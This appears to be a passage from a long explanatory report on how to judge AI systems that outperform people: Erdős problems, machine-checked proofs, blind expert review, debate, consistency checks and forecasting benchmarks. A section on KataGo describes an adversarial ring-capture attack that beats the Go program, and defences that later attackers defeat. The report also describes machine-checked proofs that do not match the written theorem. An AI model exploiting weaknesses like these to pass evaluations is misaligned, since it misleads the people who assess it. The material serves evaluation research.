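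Later attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, brought Astra's total to five solved problems at a cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. The five include successes from repeated tries, so the fair success rate for a single $300 attempt is still 3%.

That figure probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result that the proof used.

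By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs that month. This 25% isn't comparable to Astra's 3%, because the solutions weren't limited to one attempt at $300. A model whose training data include the published solutions could reproduce them, so Epoch AI suggests comparing future models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training ended.

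A fixed list also includes the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-searching system on 353 statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine statements, which unambiguously solved only four problems. Announcing only the nine would have sounded far more impressive than reporting a 2.5% success rate. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses the same bias by testing models on a random sample of mathematicians' published conjectures.

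### Why "unsolved" doesn't mean beyond human ability

The oldest of the five problems that Astra solved dates from 1931. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* whole numbers if no two selections from the set have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 has this property, and so does the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

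Before 2026, the best known construction for large sets brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

Nobody had done this before, but as with the Rubik's Cube records, that is weak evidence that nobody could. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Astra's argument uses linear algebra to build the required sets, and Bloom has already recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he finds more natural. A specialist might have found the argument next year or never tried that approach.

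Choosing problems that people have already failed to solve also biases the comparison against them. If two equally able solvers each have a 5% chance of solving any given problem, and an assessor gives the second 68 problems that the first has failed, the second will solve three or four on average, while the first is counted as having solved none. To correct for this, the assessor would also have to give people problems that the AI system had failed.

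This objection weakens as human effort grows, because many specialists working on a problem for decades are less likely to have missed a solution by chance. A problem's age is a poor guide to that effort, since many Erdős problems were forgotten until Bloom listed them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a problem that Will Brian and Paul Larson posed in a 2019 paper and couldn't solve then or in several later attempts. An AI system solved it, but a few attempts by the people who posed a problem are much weaker evidence of a human limit than the work on Erdős's 1931 problem.

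A better test would be to announce that a system has settled a problem, keep the proof secret for a few months, and pay several teams of specialists to find a proof. If a team succeeded, the result would be within human range. If they all failed, that would be better evidence of a human limit than the problem's long presence on a list of open problems, since the teams would know that a proof existed. The teams should be told no more than the system was, although just knowing that the problem has been solved can help them.

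### A provenance check

A reader who meets a claim that an AI system has discovered something can ask where the result came from:

1. What exactly did the system produce? A reference to a paper, a hypothesis and a complete proof deserve different kinds of credit.
2. Who searched for earlier work? A specialist's search is worth much more than the word "open" on a website, and the search should cover partial results and the authors' previous papers.
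3. When did the training data end, and what else could the system read? This includes web searches, attached files and earlier conversations with researchers.
4. What did people contribute? They may have chosen a promising problem, suggested a method or corrected mistakes along the way.
5. How many problems did the system attempt, how many times, and at what cost?
6. How hard had trained people tried, and with what time and tools?

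Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture does well on most of these questions. The model produced a full proof that passed an automatic check. Bloom, who knows the literature on these problems unusually well, had listed the conjecture as open, and Epoch AI says no model it tested had training data recent enough to include a solution. The model worked offline, without mathematical help. Two of its four attempts succeeded, and they cost $405 and $1,384, both above the benchmark's limit. People had published partial results on the problem for decades.

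The main doubt is how much of the argument is new. Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians haven't yet properly digested the proofs and that it can take experts time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

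## Judging outputs that no human can match

Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture passed an automatic check, so people could accept it before anyone fully understood it. Few tasks have such a check. Researchers usually grade a system's answers against people's answers, so the system loses marks when its answer is right and the human answer is wrong.

Suppose that an answer key for yes-or-no questions is right 95% of the time, a system is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The system disagrees with the key whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 6.8% of questions, so it scores 93.2%. A person who is right 95% of the time and shares half of the key's mistakes, perhaps from having read the same textbooks, disagrees with the key on only 5% of questions and scores 95%. The test ranks the person above the system, although the system makes fewer than half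 as many mistakes.

Researchers have several ways round this, but each needs something that many tasks lack.

### Waiting for the outcome

In chess, the rules determine who has won, even if nobody understands the winning moves. Experiments can play the same role in science. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures researchers could confirm in the laboratory, though this took time. Assessors can also score forecasts once the outcomes are known.

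The outcomes must arrive in time to be useful, and there must be enough of them to rule out luck. If 55% of patients recover on doctors' treatment plans and 60% on a system's, a trial needs about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A government choosing an energy policy gets one outcome, decades later, and never sees what the rejected policy would have done.

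The measured outcome may also be the wrong one. A hospital that counts only deaths within 30 days won't notice harm that a treatment causes a year later.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for a real-world outcome, but long proofs exhaust human referees. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales then began a project to check it by computer. The project ran from 2003 to 2014.

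AI systems now write such computer-checkable proofs, usually in Lean. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 gives an idea of how much of an AI system's mathematics these proofs cover. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, a total of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

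A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It has also revised fourteen others, and about 42% of the main results have a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, so it is tempting to conclude that the papers with Lean code must be right. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained on his blog why that doesn't follow, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Code written by an AI system needs four tests first:

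1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile without errors?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

As of November 12, Buzzard said, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Buzzard's finding that of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but readers could easily misread this as a claim that the code proves the paper's result.

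Faults in Lean are rarer, but they exist. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of the theorem appearing as checked in Lean 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Even when the code passes all four tests, the Lean proof may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. Astra found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the original argument would have accepted a faulty proof.

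The same thing happened on a much larger scale with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing to infinity in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down, and published a written proof and a Lean version.

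Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper's proof differs from the one in the Lean code. At one point the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean result is weaker because it uses *m* + 5, a difference that comes from the two proofs summing different series. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). So the theorem looks secure, but mathematicians still have to referee the paper as usual before relying on its intermediate results.

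Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. But people can still compare a particular proof with its translation one lemma at a time. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker meant to make that comparison easier by matching each step in the text to a named piece of code.

### Where verification stood in November 2026

The largest test so far came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge worked with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather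 than as a conventional paper.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement.

The fourth criterion needed special care. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors in Lean 4.33.1. That version is one of those with the bug that Trail of Bits found, so approval by the official checker alone would have left some doubt. But several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check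 new results* points out that these checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Nobody has read the whole argument. Alpöge said that his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, and that he was publishing before he had mastered the mathematics around the proof. Reading those pages at ten minutes each would take 20 years of full-time work.

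Other recent claims have been checked less. A committee of five physicists reviewed OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. They accepted it after checking that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version and had not released it.

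OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result allows an outside force to push the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed a breakdown without any force, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that they hadn't yet released a data file needed to check a key step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of these three problems, said OpenAI's result had "apparently" settled the Navier–Stokes one. It won't consider awarding a prize until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

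Formal checking is the best available way to judge work that nobody can follow, but only for claims that someone can state exactly. Nobody can write "this treatment is right for this patient" in Lean, for example. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is new or worth proving.

### Expert judges who don't know who answered

Where no outcome or formal check is available, assessors can ask experts to judge the answers. Saralajew and colleagues propose a blind version in which a lead expert sets tasks and each task goes at random to either another expert or the AI system. The lead expert accepts or rejects each solution under written guidelines, without knowing that an AI system is involved.

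The assessor then compares the acceptance rates for expert outputs and system outputs, *p*(expert) and *p*(system). Saralajew and colleagues call the system superhuman if its rate is much higher. They compare this to medical laboratory testing, in which a lead laboratory sends specimens to another laboratory and marks the results without knowing whether a person or a machine analysed them. The assessor can also include tasks with known answers to check that the judge is following the guidelines.

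This removes the answer key that penalised the system in the opening example. The lead expert must be able to evaluate solutions, even if that takes a long time, but doesn't have to be able to solve the tasks. Saralajew and colleagues say that no assessment is possible if the expert can't evaluate solutions.

Judges may recognise some good answers and miss others. Suppose an expert answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a system answers 98 correctly, but 20 of the system's correct answers rest on something the judge doesn't know. If the judge rejects half of those 20 and all the wrong answers from both sides, the judge accepts 88% of the system's answers and 90% of the expert's, ranking the system lower even though it got more questions right.

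Judges may also be too generous, because confident and fluent writing is easy to mistake for correct reasoning. Most of the confident proofs in First Proof's first round failed expert review, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised work is hard to establish without experts. Blinding doesn't solve this, and it can fail if the judge recognises the way a chatbot writes. Saralajew and colleagues require that the judge can't identify the solver from the language, which might mean having someone rewrite every answer in a common format.

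Judges who have worked on the same question are harder to impress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

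The original authors knew the questions unusually well, but they may also have favoured their own approach. With only two cases, both rejected, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 78% by the formula used earlier for small comparison groups. The study is better evidence that completing the engineering doesn't guarantee acceptable research than of how often such agents fail.

Some researchers try to help the judge instead of looking for a better one. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. Researchers hope the judge can spot a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed to it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time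 after a debate and 60% without one.

That is a large improvement, but these judges lacked only the text, and any of them could have answered the questions by reading the story. The debaters could also support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against it. The result doesn't show that debate would help a judge who couldn't understand the relevant material even after reading it.

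### Inferring accuracy from imperfect labels

If several people label the same examples, their disagreements put an upper limit on how accurate they can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this limit to compare a model with people when nobody knows the correct labels.

Suppose two annotators are each right a share *a* of the time. If their successes are independent, both are right on *a*² of the examples, and if they tend to succeed on the same examples, the share is higher. Whenever both are right, they agree. Their rate of agreement is therefore at least *a*², so *a* can't be more than the square root of that rate. For *K* annotators, Xu and colleagues prove that the average accuracy is at most

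*U* = √[(1/*K*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*i* and *j* agree)]

The sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 1, so the bound is looser than necessary when there are few annotators.

As a lower bound on the model's true accuracy, Xu and colleagues use *L*, the rate at which the model agrees with the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. The bound holds if, on examples where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. In the opening example, the system's score of 93.2% was a lower bound on its true accuracy of 98%. If *L* is greater than *U*, the model beats the average annotator.

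For example, suppose each pair among three annotators agrees 80% of the time. Three of the nine terms in the sum are 1 and six are 0.8, so *U* = √(7.8/9), or 93.1%. A model that agrees with the annotators' majority vote 95% of the time passes.

These rates are estimates from a sample, so the test has to allow for sampling error. Xu and colleagues pick two margins, *t* and *u*, such that *L* − *t* = √(*U*² + *u*). With *N* examples, the chance that sampling error has produced a false pass is then at most exp(−2*Nt*²) + exp(−2*Nu*²). In the example above, 1,000 examples give no guarantee, and it takes about 12,000 to reach 95% confidence.

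The assumption about the model is the weak point, because models often learn from human labels and can pick up human mistakes. Suppose the three annotators split two to one on 30% of yes-or-no questions, which produces the 80% agreement above, and the majority is wrong in a third of those splits. The average annotator is then right 86.7% of the time. A model that repeats all of the majority's mistakes and makes its own on another 5% of the questions agrees with the majority 95% of the time, so it passes even though it is right only 85% of the time, less often than the average annotator.

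Nobody can check this assumption directly without the correct labels, so Xu and colleagues tested it on artificial tasks where they knew the labels. They then applied the method to existing language tests and concluded that, under their assumptions, some models were very probably superhuman at judging sentiment and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. "Superhuman" here means better than a randomly chosen annotator, so the conclusion doesn't cover experts, or even the same annotators voting together.

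### Consistency checks

An assessor who can't tell whether an answer is correct may still notice that two answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They found that a strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations to positions that were equivalent under the rules, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

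A consistency check can find errors without an answer key or an expert who can match the system. It requires only a rule that correct answers must obey, such as that a worse criminal record shouldn't help a defendant. If two answers together break the rule, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A program that rates every chess position as even will never contradict itself, but its ratings contain no information about the positions. A system can also be consistently wrong, for instance if it learned a false claim that was repeated in thousands of documents.

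A contradiction also doesn't show that a system is worse than people. Human judges are inconsistent too, and the chess engine in the study was far stronger than human players despite its errors. To compare a system's consistency with people's, an assessor would have to give people the same pairs of questions, with enough time between the questions in each pair that they don't remember their first answer.

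### The Go program that amateurs can beat

Even a fair test with a reliable answer key can mislead if it reports only an average. Burden asked about a hypothetical chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, and a similar case has since occurred in Go.

KataGo is a Go program that is much stronger than human professionals in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to defeat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs can beat the attacker. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounding that ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it.

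People can use the same attack. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, so the weakness isn't limited to KataGo.

Whether KataGo exceeds trained humans therefore depends on what their training includes. Someone who has studied only ordinary Go will lose almost every game against it, but a player who has learned this trick can win most of them. As with the retinal photographs, people could learn the trick only after a computer had found it.

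KataGo's ordinary results would hardly reveal the problem. If one opponent in a thousand knew the trick and won 97% of the time, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

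Burden argues that the point of evaluating a system is to predict how it will perform in use. A high average score is a good predictor if future cases resemble the test, but a poor one if the system will face people who have studied its weaknesses and can repeat any trick that works, as a spam filter does. Before claiming that a system reliably outperforms trained humans under those conditions, an assessor should pay capable attackers to look for failures. The assessor should also report how much access, time and computing power the attackers had, because finding no failures is stronger evidence when the search was more thorough.

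## Forecasting as a test of question-answering systems

Forecasting avoids much of the trouble with answer keys because forecasts can be checked against what happens. A forecaster states the probability of a specific event, such as a central bank cutting interest rates next month. A forecasting system only answers questions, so forecasting is a natural way to test an Oracle. People and systems can read the same public news, and a system can't have memorised an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

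AI forecasts can also be compared with those of **superforecasters**, a well-studied group of people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

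### The Brier score

The **Brier score** is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, (*f* − *o*)². Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast three events:

| Event | Happened? | Ana | Her score | Ben | His score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
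| Interest rate cut | yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Minister resigns | no | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Rail strike | no | 60% | 0.36 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.137 | | 0.113 |

Ana was closer on two of the three events, but Ben has the better average because squaring penalises large misses heavily. If the strike had gone ahead, Ana would have averaged 0.07 and Ben 0.18. One event can therefore reverse the ranking, and three events are too few to judge who is the better forecaster.

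If an event's true probability is *p*, a forecaster who says *f* can expect a score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first part is zero when *f* = *p*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The second part remains even for a perfect forecaster, and is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance. A low score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, so comparisons between forecasters should use the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

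### Asking about the past

Waiting for events is slow, so some researchers use questions whose answers are already known and try to restrict the system to articles published before the event. Phan and colleagues did this in 2024 with 177 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and claimed superhuman accuracy. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, their system's Brier score was 0.0934 and the Metaculus crowd's was 0.0952.

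Before adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The researchers improved its score with Platt scaling, a formula that makes a forecaster's probabilities more or less extreme, but they didn't apply it to the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi, who had worked on a similar system, ran an informal test on other questions and couldn't reproduce the result.

Some of the answers may also have leaked to the system. Search engines sometimes misdate articles, and a model's training data may include events after its supposed cut-off. If a leak cut a question's score from about 0.095 to zero, three or four leaks among the 177 questions would account for the system's whole lead.

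A later system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. Leaks on about 3% of the questions could account for the 0.003 lead, and because a system may read many search results for each question, the share of questions affected could be higher than 1.65%.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) rules out such leaks by asking only about the future. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the rest from databases by filling in templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each of these "dataset questions" requires eight forecasts, for dates from one week to ten years ahead.

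AI developers receive their questions 24 hours before the deadline. For the human baseline, Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions from the same pool and gave them to members of the public and to superforecasters. In this first round, the superforecasters' median forecast was clearly more accurate than the best model's forecasts. The best models were only about as accurate as the median member of the public.

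Two years later the gap had nearly closed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a gap of the observed size would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That doesn't prove they are, because a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference.

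Cassi's system also became the first named entry to rank above superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess gets 50, according to Epoch AI. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, gives August scores of 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for superforecasters. In April, however, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had given superforecasters 80.3 and the best AI system 75.8.

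Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024. To compare them with systems that answered later questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. It then adds a constant that reflects the difficulty of the whole pool and converts the result, *B*, to an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*). The constant rose as harder questions joined the pool, which lowered the superforecasters' index by almost five points even though their forecasts hadn't changed.

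The scores before that conversion are easier to interpret. Superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on other questions, a difference of 0.0047. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the ranking could easily be due to luck. If results vary from question to question by a typical amount, an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference would require roughly 1,500 questions answered by both sides.

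The human baseline has also drawn objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its point about teamwork is fair. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* argued the opposite, that comparing one model with the median of many superforecasters is unfair to the model. The baseline pools many people's answers but not their reasoning, so it falls between an individual forecaster and a team working together. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

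### Seeing the crowd's answer

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the deadline. If a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens is priced at 36 cents, the crowd's forecast is roughly 36%. Seeing this price helps forecasters a lot. Dominus found that the benchmark's own test models had a median score of 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it.

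Submitting the market price unchanged would score 70.9. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than that. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat it. Chance alone would make about two of the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market look that good. But other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the test, so luck is a less convincing explanation.

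The superforecasters had the same hint, so it doesn't explain away Cassi's result. But a score of 76 means that a forecaster added about five points to what the crowd already knew, and it doesn't show how well the same forecaster would do on a question no crowd has considered. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. Copying could explain this, but so could independently reaching the same conclusions as the market.

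### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a comparison with fresher human forecasts. Each season, some of its best forecasters, called Pros, answer questions that AI systems ("bots") are also answering. The comparison uses each side's forecast at one set moment, so nobody gains by updating more often. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a positive score would mean that a team of leading bots had beaten the Pros:

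| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either the Pros or the bots might be well ahead. Still, the Pros' lead has shrunk from 20 points in 2025 to a difference that can't be distinguished from zero. By summer 2026, Good Judgment's remark that the Pros have always won "by a large margin" was already out of date for the bot team.

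The choice of bots makes a big difference. The team of ten scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Picking the ten by their past results is a reasonable way to find the best systems, since picking them by their scores on the test questions would also reward luck. Individual results still favour people. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot, even though 274 bots had far more chances than ten people to produce a lucky winner.

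In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was for models with a standard prompt, but the best bots do more. Cassi's system, for instance, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster. A superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

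### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Bots also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

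Most of the people and bots that enter these contests are not serious rivals. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, which put it in the top 7%. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom third of that group.

A contest with many entrants also tends to produce a lucky winner. If 20 bots and 30 people took part seriously and were all equally skilled, a bot would win 40% of Cups, and the chance of a bot winning at least one of three Cups would be 78%. Bots would take the top two places in about 16% of Cups. The 2026 result is therefore good evidence that bots can compete with strong human entrants, but weak evidence that they are better. Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for bots when the Cup ended, which suggests that its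 win wasn't just luck.

The scoring may also have helped. Forecasters earn more points the longer they stay close to the right answer, which rewards noticing news quickly. A bot can check every question each hour, but a person with a job probably won't. The bot could therefore score higher because it updates faster, even if its judgement on a given day is no better.

The people in the Cup weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they shared only $5,000 in prizes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The human entrants may also have used AI, since leading forecasters already rely on it for research. A comparison with unaided people would need a ban on AI use, which the organisers would struggle to enforce.

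### Picking successful ventures

People who invest in new companies have to forecast which will succeed, though they rarely write down probabilities. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a study by Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and two colleagues. They used 30 live crowdfunding projects, all launched after the AI models' training had ended. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and ranked the projects by how much money they predicted each would raise.

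The comparison group was 346 managers and three investors with MBA training. At best, the humans picked the more successful project in three out of five pairs, where guessing would get half right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked it in nearly four out of five. Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament* gives the Spearman's rank correlation between the model's ranking and the real one as 0.74. A perfect ranking would score 1, and one unrelated to the outcome would score 0.

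Thirty projects is a small sample, but the gap is large. By a standard approximation, the 90% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.55 to 0.86, while getting 60% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Gemini was the best of several models, so its score probably includes some luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

It is much less certain that the result extends to the best human investors. Only three investors took part, and Csaszar points out that this field has no recognised champion to compare with a machine. The study also measured money raised from the public, which is only one part of a venture's success, since a project can raise a large sum and never deliver a product.

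Combining the human and AI judgements produced worse forecasts than the AI's alone. This is to be expected when one forecaster is much less accurate and adds little new information. People might still help in other cases, since an investor who had met the founders might know something that the models didn't.

Someone deciding on a policy usually wants a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen *if* the policy goes ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show that the policy causes the outcome. For example, if crime tends to rise in cities that hire more police, the hiring may be a response to crime.

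### How much room is there above people?

If superforecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI systems will soon stop improving at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Perhaps the simple models had already captured most of what was predictable.

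*Astral Codex Ten* replies that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable, for example with salary caps that stop one team from hiring all the best players, so even a great advance in forecasting looks small. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model that used only which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market did better by another 0.4. The blog gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people.

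In the Brier formula, the term *p*(1 − *p*) is the part of the score that a forecaster can't reduce, but *p* depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a cabinet has secretly decided whether to call an election, and the public evidence suggests a 30% chance that it will. However well outside forecasters reason about that evidence, they can't expect a score below 0.21, while anyone who was in the room can score zero.

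Human forecasters lack some information only because it is inconvenient to get. Telling the Future says that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Few people would do that for a single question, so a system can outperform human forecasters simply by reading more. The startup Mantic gives its system paywalled data, which the human group would also need for a fair comparison.

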